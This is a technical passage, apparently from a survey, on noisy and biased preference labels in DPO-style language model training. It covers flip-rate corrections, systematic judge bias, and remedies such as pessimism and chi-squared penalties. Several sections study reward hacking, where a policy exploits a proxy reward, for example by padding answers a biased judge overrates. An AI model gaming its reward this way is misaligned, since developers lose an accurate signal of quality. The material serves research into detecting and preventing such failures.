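| Learned weights | 1.48 | 1.53 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.61 | 1.24 |

Smoothing did worse than plain DPO in every column, as it had on IMDb, and the robust loss did best in every column. But in *CompassDPO* (2026), which used safety data with up to 30% of labels flipped, performance declined more slowly with either smoothing or the robust loss than with plain DPO, though still noticeably. Dr. DPO was the strongest of the existing methods. The evidence for correcting random flips is therefore fairly consistent, while the effect of smoothing depends on the task.

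### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

In practice the developer has only an estimate of $\varepsilon$ from the audit. If the robust loss uses $\hat\varepsilon$ instead of the true rate, unlimited data lead it to the preference

$$\hat p=\frac{q-\hat\varepsilon}{1-2\hat\varepsilon}.$$

The table shows the result for a true preference of 0.9 and a true flip rate of 0.2.

| Assumed flip rate | Learned preference | Learned margin |
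|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| 0.3 | above 1 | grows without limit |

Underestimating the error rate gives a partial correction, while overestimating it can make the policy certain of a response that a tenth of people would reject. In the running example, a developer who assumes a rate of 15% when the true rate is 21.4% gets a margin of 1.56 on this pair, which is still better than plain DPO's 0.99. If the developer assumes 21.4% when the true rate is 15%, the margin is 4.6, and on pairs where more than 91% of people agree, the margin has no upper limit. It is therefore sensible to use the lower end of the audit's interval and to check against held-out human labels before raising the estimate.

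Low rates seem to work better on real data too. Chowdhury and colleagues tried rates from 0.1 to 0.4 on Anthropic's dialogue data and got the best accuracy with 0.1, although Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in that dataset are noisy. Some of that noise is probably honest disagreement, which a flip correction should leave alone. At a rate of 0.1, the robust loss improved Llama-2-7B's win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for plain DPO and 39.2% for smoothing.

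Methods that protect against label noise can do worse than plain DPO when no noise has been added. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tests its method, DPO-PRO, on writing reward functions from commands about prioritizing health workers. Without added noise, plain DPO had a win rate of 55.0%, compared with 40.0% for Dr. DPO, another robust method, and 35.3% for DPO-PRO. With low noise the order reversed, with DPO-PRO at 63.9%, Dr. DPO at 54.8% and plain DPO at 45.0%. Neither robust method is the signed correction described above, but that correction carries a similar risk. A developer with an accurate label source should compare any correction with plain DPO before adopting it.

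### Corrections that need no flip rate

Nishimori and colleagues avoid estimating $\varepsilon$ by using a symmetric loss, for which $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)$ is a constant $K$ at every margin $z$. With flips, the average loss on a pair whose correct label gives the margin $z$ becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\ell(z)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-z)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)+\varepsilon K.$$

With the sigmoid loss, $\ell(z)=1/(1+e^{z})$, random label flips only rescale the loss and add a constant, so the best policy is the same as with clean labels at any flip rate below one half. The logistic loss in DPO lacks this property. But the sigmoid loss recovers only which response is better. Even with clean labels and a true preference of 60%, it pushes the margin towards infinity, so the developer has to control the policy's confidence in some other way.

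Their framework also covers errors in only one direction, such as a bias towards the first response. If the order of the responses is random, these errors act like symmetric flips at the average rate. Nishimori and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always favours GPT-4 over GPT-3.5, but this annotator is wrong on every pair where GPT-3.5 did better, which breaks their condition that both error rates stay below one half.

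Another approach gives each pair its own weight. Qu and colleagues show that if labels favouring A get weight $g^+$ and labels favouring B get weight $g^-$, DPO's margin changes by $\log(g^+/g^-)$. To restore 2.20 from 1.05, labels for the better response would have to count 3.2 times as much as labels for the worse one. Choosing that ratio requires knowing which response is better, so their method uses the policy's current implicit rewards as a guide. Each training step works as follows:

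1. A small network reads the difference and the sum of the two implicit rewards for each pair and returns a weight between 0 and 1.
2. The policy makes a trial update with those weights.
3. The method translates some prompts into Chinese and back, and checks whether the updated policy prefers the same response as before. It ignores pairs on which the policy is less than 60% confident.
4. It adjusts the weighting network to improve that consistency, then makes the real update to the policy.

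None of these steps uses clean labels or a flip rate. On summaries with 20% of labels flipped, the network gave correct labels an average weight of 0.72 and flipped ones 0.33. On dialogue with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights barely distinguished correct labels from flipped ones.

The method scored highest in all six columns of the comparison, but each score has a standard error of about 0.03. Its lead over the next best method is clear only for dialogue at 30% and, by a smaller margin, for summaries at 40%. Raising the confidence threshold from 60% to 70% lowered the score on summaries at 20% from 1.48 to 1.34, below Dr. DPO's. A fixed rule that weights each pair by how much the policy agrees with its label did nearly as well in several settings, which suggests that much of the gain comes from giving less weight to labels the policy disagrees with. That works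 while the policy is mostly right, but it doesn't correct mistakes the policy shares with the judge.

### Why close pairs resist correction

Some methods go further and reverse the labels that look wrong. *PLC-DPO* (2026) treats each pair as clean, flipped or tied during training. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison a weight from 1 (trust the label) through one half (ignore it) to 0 (reverse it). A penalty keeps the weight at 1 unless the fitted policy strongly contradicts the label.

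Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on any such method. Suppose an analyst knows a pair's true margin $d$, sees one label, and considers a flip as likely as no flip. The analyst will still misjudge whether it flipped with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}},$$

which is 27% at a margin of 1 and 0.7% at a margin of 5. Identifying every flip in a batch of $n$ pairs takes margins of the order of $\log n$. For 20,000 pairs that is about 10, or a preference of 99.995%, which few open-ended responses will ever have.

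The case for reversing a label is even weaker when the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is below one half. A label that contradicts the true majority is more likely to be a flip than an honest minority view only when the majority's share $p$ exceeds $1-\varepsilon$. At a flip rate of 0.2 and $p=0.73$, about 60% of contradicting labels reflect honest minority views. Even at $p=0.9$, about 31% do. Reversing contradicting labels therefore makes people seem to agree more than they do.

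In Luo and colleagues' language-model experiments, their method's win rate did not fall as they raised the flip rate from 10% to 30%, and it exceeded the win rate of DPO trained on the clean labels. Recovering the clean labels could at best match DPO trained on them, so part of the gain must come from something else. The method may have corrected errors already in the "clean" data or removed minority preferences that the experiment's judge would not reward. Their consistency proof also assumes an initial fit that already points in the right direction, which a developer can't take for granted on new prompts.

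### Soft labels

Soft labels preserve uncertainty by replacing the single verdict on each pair with an estimate $\hat p$ of the share of people who would prefer the first response. The estimate can come from several people's votes, a judge's probabilities or a reward model's scores. If $\hat p$ is accurate, using it in place of the fixed $1-\varepsilon$ in the smoothing formula leads DPO to exactly the right margin. Smoothing labels that are already noisy does harm, but here the formula fits a known probability.

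If some votes are flipped, the developer has to correct for the flips first. With a flip rate of 0.2, an observed share of 0.74 corresponds to a true share of $(0.74-0.2)/0.6=0.90$.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) argues against matching the estimated probability. Its alternative, GDPO, multiplies the policy's margin by $2\hat p-1$ inside the DPO loss. This multiplier is 0.9 for a pair with $\hat p=0.95$, 0.1 for one with $\hat p=0.55$, and 0 for an even split, which therefore has no effect on training. At the start of training, the two methods give the same gradient for any given pair. Later, the smoothing formula stops widening the margin once the policy's preference equals $\hat p$, while GDPO continues to widen it.

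With soft labels simulated by a PaLM 2 model, training with GDPO produced better responses than training with the smoothing formula, especially when most labels were only moderately confident. A model trained with the smoothing formula could predict preferences accurately and still generate worse text. In a simple simulation with 100 possible actions, the model trained with it gave the highest probability to a common action with a low reward. GDPO gave more probability to actions with high rewards, but its margins no longer estimate how strongly people prefer a response. A developer who plans to reuse the implicit reward as a labeller in the next round might therefore prefer the smoothing formula.

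### Flip rates that depend on the quality gap

A single flip rate is rarely realistic, because a labeller is more likely to confuse two similar responses than two very different ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the flip probability as a function of the content and the relation between the responses. A simpler model uses only the quality gap. Suppose a judge's score for each response equals its true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$, and the higher score wins. The difference between the two errors has standard deviation $s\sqrt2$, so with a true gap $\Delta$ the flip rate is

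$$\varepsilon(\Delta)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{s\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the Thurstone or probit model, to which Chowdhury and colleagues say their bounds also extend. The last column of the table gives the flip rate times the gap, which is the reward that a policy loses on average by following one label.

| True gap | Flip rate | Clean pairs that 20,000 are worth | Average reward lost |
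|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2s$ | 44% | 250 | $0.09s$ |
| $s$ | 24% | 5,400 | $0.24s$ |
| $2s$ | 8% | 14,200 | $0.16s$ |
| $3s$ | 2% | 18,700 | $0.05s$ |

Labels are least accurate when two responses are nearly equal in quality, but choosing the wrong one then does little harm. Errors do the most harm when the quality gap is about the size of the scorer's noise. Money for extra labels is therefore better spent on pairs with moderate gaps than on pairs that are nearly tied.

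An average flip rate hides these differences. If half the batch has a gap of $3s$ and half a gap of $0.2s$, the average rate is 23%. A robust loss set to 23% corrects too little for the close pairs and far too much for the clear ones, where only 2% of labels are wrong, and it pushes the clear pairs' margins up without limit. The audit's flip rates can be used to set a separate correction for each margin band, although scored margins only approximate true gaps. *When Human Preferences Flip* instead learns the rate for each pair, but Luo and colleagues note that this works only if the model of the flip probability is right.

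Harder prompts make labels noisier in two ways. The policy's responses are often similar in quality, for example because they all fail, so $\Delta$ is small. It is also harder to judge which response is right, so $s$ is large. Suppose an easy prompt has a gap of 1 and scorer noise of 0.5, while a hard one has a gap of 0.5 and noise of 1. Going from the easy prompt to the hard one raises the flip rate from 8% to 36% and the sample multiplier from 1.4 to 13. J-Zero's solver-over-challenger labels followed this pattern.

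Choosing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of several responses widens the gap, but it helps least on prompts whose labels are most often wrong. Suppose the true quality of a prompt's responses is also normally distributed. If it varies as much as the scorer's noise, the flip rate is 25% for a random pair and roughly 6% for the highest- and lowest-scoring of six. On a hard prompt where true quality varies only a fifth as much as the noise, the same selection lowers the rate only from 44% to about 36%. Even if all six responses were equally good, the top and bottom scores would differ by $2.5s$ on average, which eva would count as informativeness.

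## What systematic label errors cost

More labels can average out random errors but not systematic ones. The harm from systematic errors depends on which responses the judge misrates and how often the policies produce those responses.

### Deriving the bound

Suppose training finds the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest expected proxy reward $\hat r$. With prompts from $D$ in every average, the suboptimality gap is

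$$\begin{aligned}
J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi) &= \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r^*]\\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^*-\hat r]+\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\hat r]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r]\big)+\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r-r^*]\\
&\le \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^*-\hat r]+\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r-r^*].
\end{aligned}$$

The second line adds and subtracts each policy's proxy reward. No policy earns more proxy reward than $\hat\pi$, so the bracket can't be positive, and the third line drops it.

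As in the penalized version of the gap, the first term measures how far the proxy underrates the best policy's responses, and the second measures how far it overrates the trained policy's responses. The bound does not include errors on responses that neither policy gives.

Suppose a short answer has a true reward of 1.0 and a padded one 0.7, and the proxy adds 0.5 for padding. The padded answer then scores 1.2, so the trained policy pads. The bound is 0.5 because the proxy rates the short answer correctly and overrates the padded one by 0.5, but the actual gap in true reward is 0.3. If padding lowered the true reward to 0.4, the padded answer would score 0.9, so the policy would give the short answer and the same bias would not reduce the true reward.

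If the proxy scores all responses to a prompt 10 points too high, the underrating term for that prompt falls by 10 and the overrating term rises by 10, so the two changes cancel. Only errors that differ between responses to the same prompt matter, so it does no harm that preference labels can't reveal a constant added to every response's score.

More labels from the same source bring $\hat r$ closer to the reward that those labels imply. If the judge's labels follow $r^*+b$, where $b$ is its bias, then with unlimited data the bound approaches

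$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[b]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[b].$$

In the padding example this is 0.5. Another 20,000 pairs would only estimate the bonus for padding more precisely.

### Two judges with the same error rate

Suppose two judges each mislabel 21% of the 20,000 pairs, or 4,200. One makes random errors. The other mislabels every pair from the 21% of prompts where the shorter response is better, and labels the rest correctly. The better response in each pair has a reward 0.5 higher than the worse one, and the policy follows the majority of the labels it has for each comparison. The table shows the average reward the policy loses per prompt.

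| Independent labels per comparison | Loss with random errors | Loss with systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 0.105 |
| 15 | 0.003 | 0.105 |

In practice the extra labels can come from similar pairs, because a network generalizes from one pair to another. Random errors then largely cancel. But the systematic judge makes the same error on all the affected prompts, so the network learns the wrong rule and applies it to new prompts of that kind.

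The robust loss can't correct systematic errors. It rescales every learned preference by the same factor, $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so it never changes which response is preferred. An audit of 400 pairs would find about 84 errors for either judge, so the developer can tell the judges apart only by splitting the audit by kind of prompt.

The permanent loss also depends on which prompts users send. If the affected kind of prompt makes up 21% of generated prompts but 60% of users' prompts, the loss rises from 0.105 to 0.30.

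### Carrying a reward model's accuracy to new prompts

Let $m$ be a reward model's mean squared error, $\mathbb{E}[(\hat r-r^*)^2]$, on held-out examples from the distribution that supplied its training data. Let $C$ be the largest ratio between the probability of a prompt and response under a new distribution and their probability under the original one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}|\hat r-r^*|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[(\hat r-r^*)^2]}\;\le\;\sqrt{C\,m}.$$

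The first inequality holds because the average size of the errors never exceeds their root mean square. The second holds because no example counts more than $C$ times as much as before. With $m=0.01$, the bound is 0.1 if the distribution stays the same ($C=1$) and 0.3 if $C=9$.

The average error can reach that limit. Suppose the reward model is wrong by 0.3 on one ninth of its original distribution and exactly right elsewhere, which gives $m=0.01$. If every new example comes from that ninth, $C$ is 9 and the average error is 0.3.

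The suboptimality bound contains two such averages, one under the best policy and one under the trained policy, and each has its own $C$. If both values of $C$ are 9, the gap could be as large as 0.6.

Changes in how often prompts and responses occur multiply. Suppose mathematics is five times as common among users' prompts as in the reward model's data. Choosing the highest-scoring of nine sampled responses makes the top-ranked responses up to nine times as likely as before. Then $C=5\times9=45$, and the bound on each term is 0.67. Policy training with $\beta=0.1$ and proxy rewards between 0 and 1 can make a response up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as under the reference policy. The bound is then about 15, which is too large to be useful for a reward that runs from 0 to 1.

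*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) uses the same kind of constant for policies trained in a learned simulator. Its bound is proportional to the constant because it starts from the average absolute error instead of the average squared error. For a reward model, this linear bound is tighter when errors are rare and large. If 1% of examples have an error of 1 and the rest have none, $m$ is again 0.01 and the average absolute error is also 0.01. With $C=9$, the linear bound is 0.09 and the square-root bound is 0.3. A developer who knows both averages can use the smaller bound.

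In an experiment with a gold reward model, a developer can calculate $m$ after subtracting each prompt's average score. A preference audit gives flip rates, which don't determine $m$, because a reward model that misorders two nearly equal responses can have the same flip rate as one that ranks a terrible response above a good one.

### Choosing prompts by score spread selects errors

Methods such as eva favour prompts on which the proxy's scores vary widely, but errors can make scores vary even when the responses are equally good. With six such responses and independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation $s$, the highest error averages $1.27s$ and the lowest $-1.27s$, so the top and bottom scores differ by about $2.5s$ on average.

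The noisiest prompts look the most informative. If all responses to each prompt are equally good, and half the prompts have $s=0.1$ and half have $s=0.3$, then sampling prompts in proportion to their spread draws three quarters of the sample from the noisier half.

Real differences in quality widen the spread too, but the spread can't tell them from error. Take two prompts whose responses' true rewards are also normally distributed:

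| | True quality varies by | Scoring error varies by | Expected spread of six scores | True gap between top and bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Prompt B | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.02 |

Prompt B is about 1.5 times as likely to enter training, but its preferred response is hardly better than the rejected one. The label is wrong on about 38% of prompts like it.

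A reward model's errors are systematic once the model is fixed. A scalar model gives the same response the same score every time, so scoring it again doesn't correct an error. Random label flips in the reward model's training data can also become systematic errors, because the trained model repeats any misjudgment they cause every time it is used.

A second reward model can reveal the problem if its errors are independent of the first one's. The developer selects prompts and pairs with the first model, then scores the chosen pairs with the second. On prompts like B, the average difference would fall from 0.77 to 0.02. This test would not detect a bias that both models share.

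### Overoptimization

Training also searches for high-scoring responses, and the harder it searches, the more overrated ones it finds. True reward may rise at first, because good responses tend to score well, and then fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton reported the pattern in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022), where they trained proxy reward models on a gold model's preferences.

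A small region of error is enough to produce it. Suppose a response's true reward equals its rank under the proxy, from 0 to 1, except that the top 5% are worth 0. A random response is then worth 0.45 on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of four responses raises the average to 0.62. With 16 responses, the average falls to 0.39, worse than choosing at random. With 50, it is 0.07, because 92% of choices come from the top 5%.

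*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) tested a version of this with 60,000 responses to one prompt and a proxy that ranked its highest-scoring responses in reverse order. When the reversal affected the top 5%, a selection rule that sometimes picks a response below the top score yielded about 10% more true reward than always picking the top one, starting at around 50 samples.

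They then trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs labelled by a gold reward model, with either clean labels or 25% label noise. A policy with 1.4 billion parameters generated 12,600 responses to each prompt. With some of the proxies trained on noisy labels, true reward rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model from the start, it was best not to select among the samples. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the noise, since a small reward model trained on limited data makes mistakes even when its labels are clean.

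Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, true reward rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once as selection gets stronger. They present this as a theorem on the "inevitability" of reward hacking, but the result is narrower because it allows true reward to keep rising. A developer with some trusted scores can therefore search for a single best setting. The results concern choosing among samples from an unchanged policy, so training can behave differently.

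Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, observed overoptimization during training. They optimized a language model against a small reward model and used a larger one's score as the true reward. When they did not penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point, true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. They did not train directly on the larger model's reward for comparison, because they found that the policy could exploit that one too. A gold reward model's score can therefore overstate the quality of any policy trained hard against a closely related proxy.

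### Harmless and helpful errors

Some errors in the proxy do no damage, as the decomposition already suggests, and a few speed training up. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove this for policy gradient training, in which the policy samples responses and makes those with above-average reward more likely. In the simplest version of their model, the logit of response $y$ (its unnormalized log-probability) grows at the rate

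$$\pi(y)\,\big(\hat r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average proxy reward. A response gains ground quickly only if it is already fairly likely and scores above the average.

This makes two kinds of error benign. If the proxy gives a response the wrong score, but the score is below the policy's average, the response usually gains no probability. This error does harm if the response is the best one, because the policy then fails to learn it. Errors on very unlikely responses also have little effect for a limited time, because the factor $\pi(y)$ is tiny. Shang and colleagues show that this holds even with exact gradients, where every response contributes to the update. But the threshold for "very unlikely" shrinks exponentially with training time, so the result gives little protection in long runs.

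The beneficial errors involve mediocre responses. Suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability 0.01, a mediocre one has reward 0.8 and probability 0.2, and all others have reward $-1$. The average reward is $-0.62$, so the mediocre response's logit grows at $0.2\times1.42=0.284$ and the best one's at $0.01\times1.62=0.016$. The policy moves quickly towards the mediocre response and can stay near it for a long time. If the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre response at $-1$, its logit falls slightly and only the best response's logit grows. Shang and colleagues prove that the time this saves has no upper limit as the best response's starting probability approaches zero.

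By the same reasoning, a bad response with a mediocre proxy score can slow training even if the policy never ends up favoring it. The decomposition misses this harm because it describes a policy that has finished maximizing the proxy, whereas the theorem is about how long that takes.

The proof covers one prompt, exact gradients and a policy whose response features are fixed and unrelated to each other. Moving the policy towards a mediocre response need not delay reaching the best one if the two have similar features, but the delay can be permanent if their features point in opposing directions.

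An experiment with Qwen3-1.7B supports the mechanism. Each prompt had two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. If the model initially met one constraint far more often than the other, giving half credit for each could teach it only the easier one, while rewarding only full success could teach it both. With constraints of similar difficulty, both schemes tended to work. But in some cases with constraints of very unequal difficulty, the model learned both quickly under half credit and failed when only full success counted.

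Shang and colleagues also tried to predict which reward models produce good policies. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. Ordinary ranking accuracy counts every reversed pair as an error. Their adjusted version doesn't count a reversal if the worse response still scores below the policy's average. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted true reward better, but its correlation with true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Knowing that some errors are harmless has so far been of limited use in choosing a reward model.

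It helps even less with DPO pairs built from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. The preferred response always scores above the sampled group's average, so a wrong label always promotes an overrated response. DPO also doesn't weight responses by their current probability, so an error on an unlikely response can still greatly affect the update.

### When any set of labels may be wrong

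Bounds for adversarial labels also cover systematic errors, because they don't assume that errors are independent. The adversary can choose which labels to flip, so a judge that fails on one kind of prompt is a special case of an adversary.

No algorithm can remove the loss from systematic label errors entirely without outside information. Suppose every label on 21% of prompts favours response A over B, and the developer knows only that these labels are either all right or all reversed. The data look the same in both cases, however many labels of this kind the developer collects, so the trained policy is the same too. If the policy gives A with probability $p$ and the better response is worth 0.5 more, its expected loss on those prompts is $0.5(1-p)$ when the labels are right and $0.5p$ when they are reversed. The worst-case loss is smallest at $p=\tfrac12$, where it is 0.25 on those prompts,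 or about 0.05 averaged over all prompts.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) bounds the effect of up to $K$ flips on DPO with a log-linear policy, the kind used in the random-flip bound. With this policy, reversing the label on pair $i$ changes the gradient of its loss by $\beta v_i$, where $v_i$ is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. This change is the same throughout training, so the developer can calculate its length, called the pair's impact score, without knowing whether the label is right.

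Their Trim-K method removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest. It makes no attempt to identify the flipped labels. With $N$ pairs, the gradient then differs from that of DPO on all the clean labels by at most

$$B+\frac{K\,\delta}{N-K}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the highest impact score among the remaining pairs, and $B$ is the error that comes from discarding useful data.

Suppose 200 of the 20,000 pairs have a score of 0.2 and the rest have a score of 0.02. With ordinary DPO, an adversary who flips 200 labels can shift the gradient by up to $200\times0.2/20{,}000=0.002$. After trimming, the remaining flips can shift it by only 0.0002, so trimming helps if $B$ is small. But if all pairs have the same score, trimming is counterproductive. At a flip rate of 21.4%, $K$ is 4,280, and all 4,280 flips could be among the 15,720 pairs left after trimming. The largest possible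 shift then rises from 0.21 to 0.27 times the common score, before counting $B$.

The theorem alone doesn't show that trimming beats ordinary DPO. With Yang and colleagues' worst-case value for $B$, the total always exceeds the limit for untrimmed data. They say that the bound doesn't rank methods, and they report that trimming helped most when flips were concentrated on high-impact pairs. They also offer a version that smoothly reduces the weight of such pairs instead of removing them.

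Another theorem limits how far the trained weights can move if training stays within a bounded region. It divides the gradient bound by a measure of the loss's curvature, which can be very small, so the limit can be loose. Both results compare the policy with one trained by DPO on clean labels, so a small deviation doesn't guarantee a small suboptimality gap. The method also needs an upper limit on $K$, which an audit can supply only if people don't share the judge's errors.

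### Pessimism

Pessimism means training on a deliberately low estimate of the reward where the data are uncertain. If the estimate $r^-$ never exceeds the true reward, the overrating term can't be positive, and the bound becomes

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^*-r^-].$$

With pessimism, the data have to cover only the best policy's responses, which theorists call single-policy coverage. Without it, they need all-policy coverage, which also includes whatever responses training selects, and nobody knows those in advance.

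Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, obtain pessimism from disagreement between models. Their method, PEPO, has three steps:

1. It divides the labelled pairs into separate subsets.
2. It trains a DPO-style policy on each subset, with a slightly smaller margin than usual.
3. It gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of these policies assigns it, after a correction for each prompt.

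A response supported by only one subset therefore gets little probability. Calculating the combined policy in full would take too much computation, so PEPO draws a response from one member and uses the others to accept or reject it. This takes longer when the members disagree. PEPO improved on DPO in tests on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

The guarantee covers a finite list of prompts and responses and assumes that the labels come from a Bradley–Terry model of the true reward. A biased judge violates that assumption, and splitting its labels doesn't fix this. Suppose four policies estimate the value of a padded answer with independent errors of standard deviation 0.2. The lowest estimate averages 0.21 below the truth, which is the intended pessimism. If all four policies have also learned a bonus of 0.5 for padding, the lowest estimate instead averages 0.29 above the truth. Training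 the policies on labels from different judges would protect against errors that the judges don't share.

### Chi-squared regularization

Another defence is to keep the policy close to responses on which the proxy is known to work. The KL penalty does this weakly for rare responses. The chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}-1\right],$$

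uses the probability ratio itself where KL uses its logarithm. Suppose a policy gives 5% of its probability to a response that had one chance in a million under the reference policy. That response adds about 0.5 to the KL divergence and 2,500 to the chi-squared divergence.

Chi-squared divergence can also tighten the coverage bound. If the reward model's data come from the reference policy, the constant $C$ in $\sqrt{Cm}$ can be replaced by $1+\chi^2$, which is never larger. The bound then depends on the average ratio instead of the worst one.

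Laidlaw and colleagues prove a related lower bound on true reward. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the reference policy's responses. Let $\hat\Delta$ be the rise in proxy reward from training and $\Delta$ the rise in true reward, each in units of its own standard deviation under the reference policy. If $\rho>0$,

$$\Delta\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\hat\Delta-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

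With $\rho=0.8$ and a proxy gain of 1 standard deviation, a policy with $\chi^2=1$, the smallest divergence that allows this proxy gain, is guaranteed a true gain of at least 0.5. If the policy reaches the same proxy reward with $\chi^2=4$, the bound is $-0.25$, so true reward may have fallen. Training that maximizes the right-hand side can avoid a loss because it can always stay at the reference policy, where both sides are zero, but a gain isn't guaranteed.

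When the data contain many prompts, the two rewards can correlate strongly even if the proxy ranks the responses to each prompt at random, because both rewards may be high on easy prompts and low on hard ones. That correlation doesn't help the policy, which can't change which prompts it receives. The developer should therefore subtract each prompt's average reward before calculating $\rho$. This doesn't change the gains that $\Delta$ and $\hat\Delta$ measure, and it makes the condition relevant to choosing between responses.

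A proxy that correlates well with the true reward on average can also rank answers backwards on some kinds of prompt. Suppose the reference policy pads half its answers to certain prompts, and the judge wrongly prefers the padded ones. A policy that always pads its answers to those prompts has a chi-squared divergence of only 1 on them. The penalty does little to prevent this because it discourages responses that are rare under the reference policy, and padded answers are common. If the correlation is high on other prompts, the bound on the overall average can still hold while answers to these prompts get worse.

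In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, the median true reward was 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty, 16.81 with the best KL penalty, and 16.37 for the starting policy. Both penalties prevented the collapse to 9.16. The 0.13 difference between them is smaller than the standard deviation across KL runs (0.27), though the chi-squared runs varied less (0.07). The researchers chose the strength of each penalty by its true reward, which a developer can't do without a gold model.

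Barla and colleagues describe $\chi^2$PO (Huang and colleagues, 2024), a DPO variant with the same kind of penalty. Its guarantee requires only single-policy coverage but assumes that the reference policy generated the responses in the data. Datasets collected from many models violate this assumption. A loop in which the policy answers its own prompts can satisfy it by using the current policy as the reference, as long as the loop doesn't filter the responses by score before pairing them.

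Pessimism and penalties leave the judge's errors uncorrected. To correct them, the developer needs accurate labels on the responses that the proxy overrates. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, find such cases by comparing how a policy trained on the proxy and a reference policy behave. They then use preference labels to learn a correction to the proxy, which mainly lowers scores that the labels contradict. In simulated tasks such as traffic control and insulin dosing, this took fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. The simulated labels came from the true reward, so the result shows the value of accurate new labels, not of more labels from the same biased judge.

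## Keeping labels reliable over repeated rounds

A frozen judge repeats its systematic errors in every round, so running more rounds can't remove them. More rounds help when some of the new labels come from a better source. The developer must then decide where to use those labels, what to carry over from one round to the next, and when to stop.

### What more rounds do to the guarantee

Theorems about iterative training usually assume that each round brings fresh labels drawn from people's true preferences. Xiong and colleagues use pessimism for fixed datasets, but under this assumption online training can also use optimism, which means deliberately trying responses whose reward is uncertain. If the policy tries an overrated response, the next labels lower its estimated reward. A frozen judge would overrate the response again, so its labels would not correct the estimate.

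Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, proves a guarantee of this kind for a method called PbPO. Each round has two steps:

1. The previous round's policy writes one response, and an exploring policy writes another that differs from it in ways that earlier pairs did not cover. A label drawn from the true preferences says which is better.
2. The method considers every reward model that fits the labels so far almost as well as the best-fitting one. It picks the policy with the largest improvement over the previous policy under the least favourable of these models.

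Keeping the previous policy gives an improvement of zero under any reward model, so the worst-case improvement is never negative. If the ground-truth reward is among the models considered, true reward can't fall from one round to the next. Over $K$ rounds, with high probability and ignoring logarithmic factors, the suboptimality gaps add up to at most the order of

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_k)\big)\;\lesssim\;\kappa\, d\sqrt{K}.$$

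Here $d$ is the number of features in the reward model, and $\kappa$ is large when some reward differences are so big that the labels are nearly unanimous. Dividing by $K$ shows that the bound on the average gap falls as $1/\sqrt K$, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves it. At least one round's policy must do as well as the average, but the theorem doesn't identify which one.

The proof assumes a reward that is linear in fixed features, prompts from one distribution, and labels from the true reward. Jia's experiments used labels from GPT-4 instead. After 300 rounds of 32 pairs, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model averaged 57.1% on five tests with fixed answers, up from 48.4%. Online DPO reached 50.8%. GPT-4's labels were evidently good enough for these tasks, but the theorem does not cover them.

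With a fixed proxy, the same mathematics describes progress towards the proxy's optimum. If $b$ is again the judge's bias and $\hat J$ is a policy's expected reward under the judge, then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_k)=\big(\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi_k)\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[b]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[b]\big).$$

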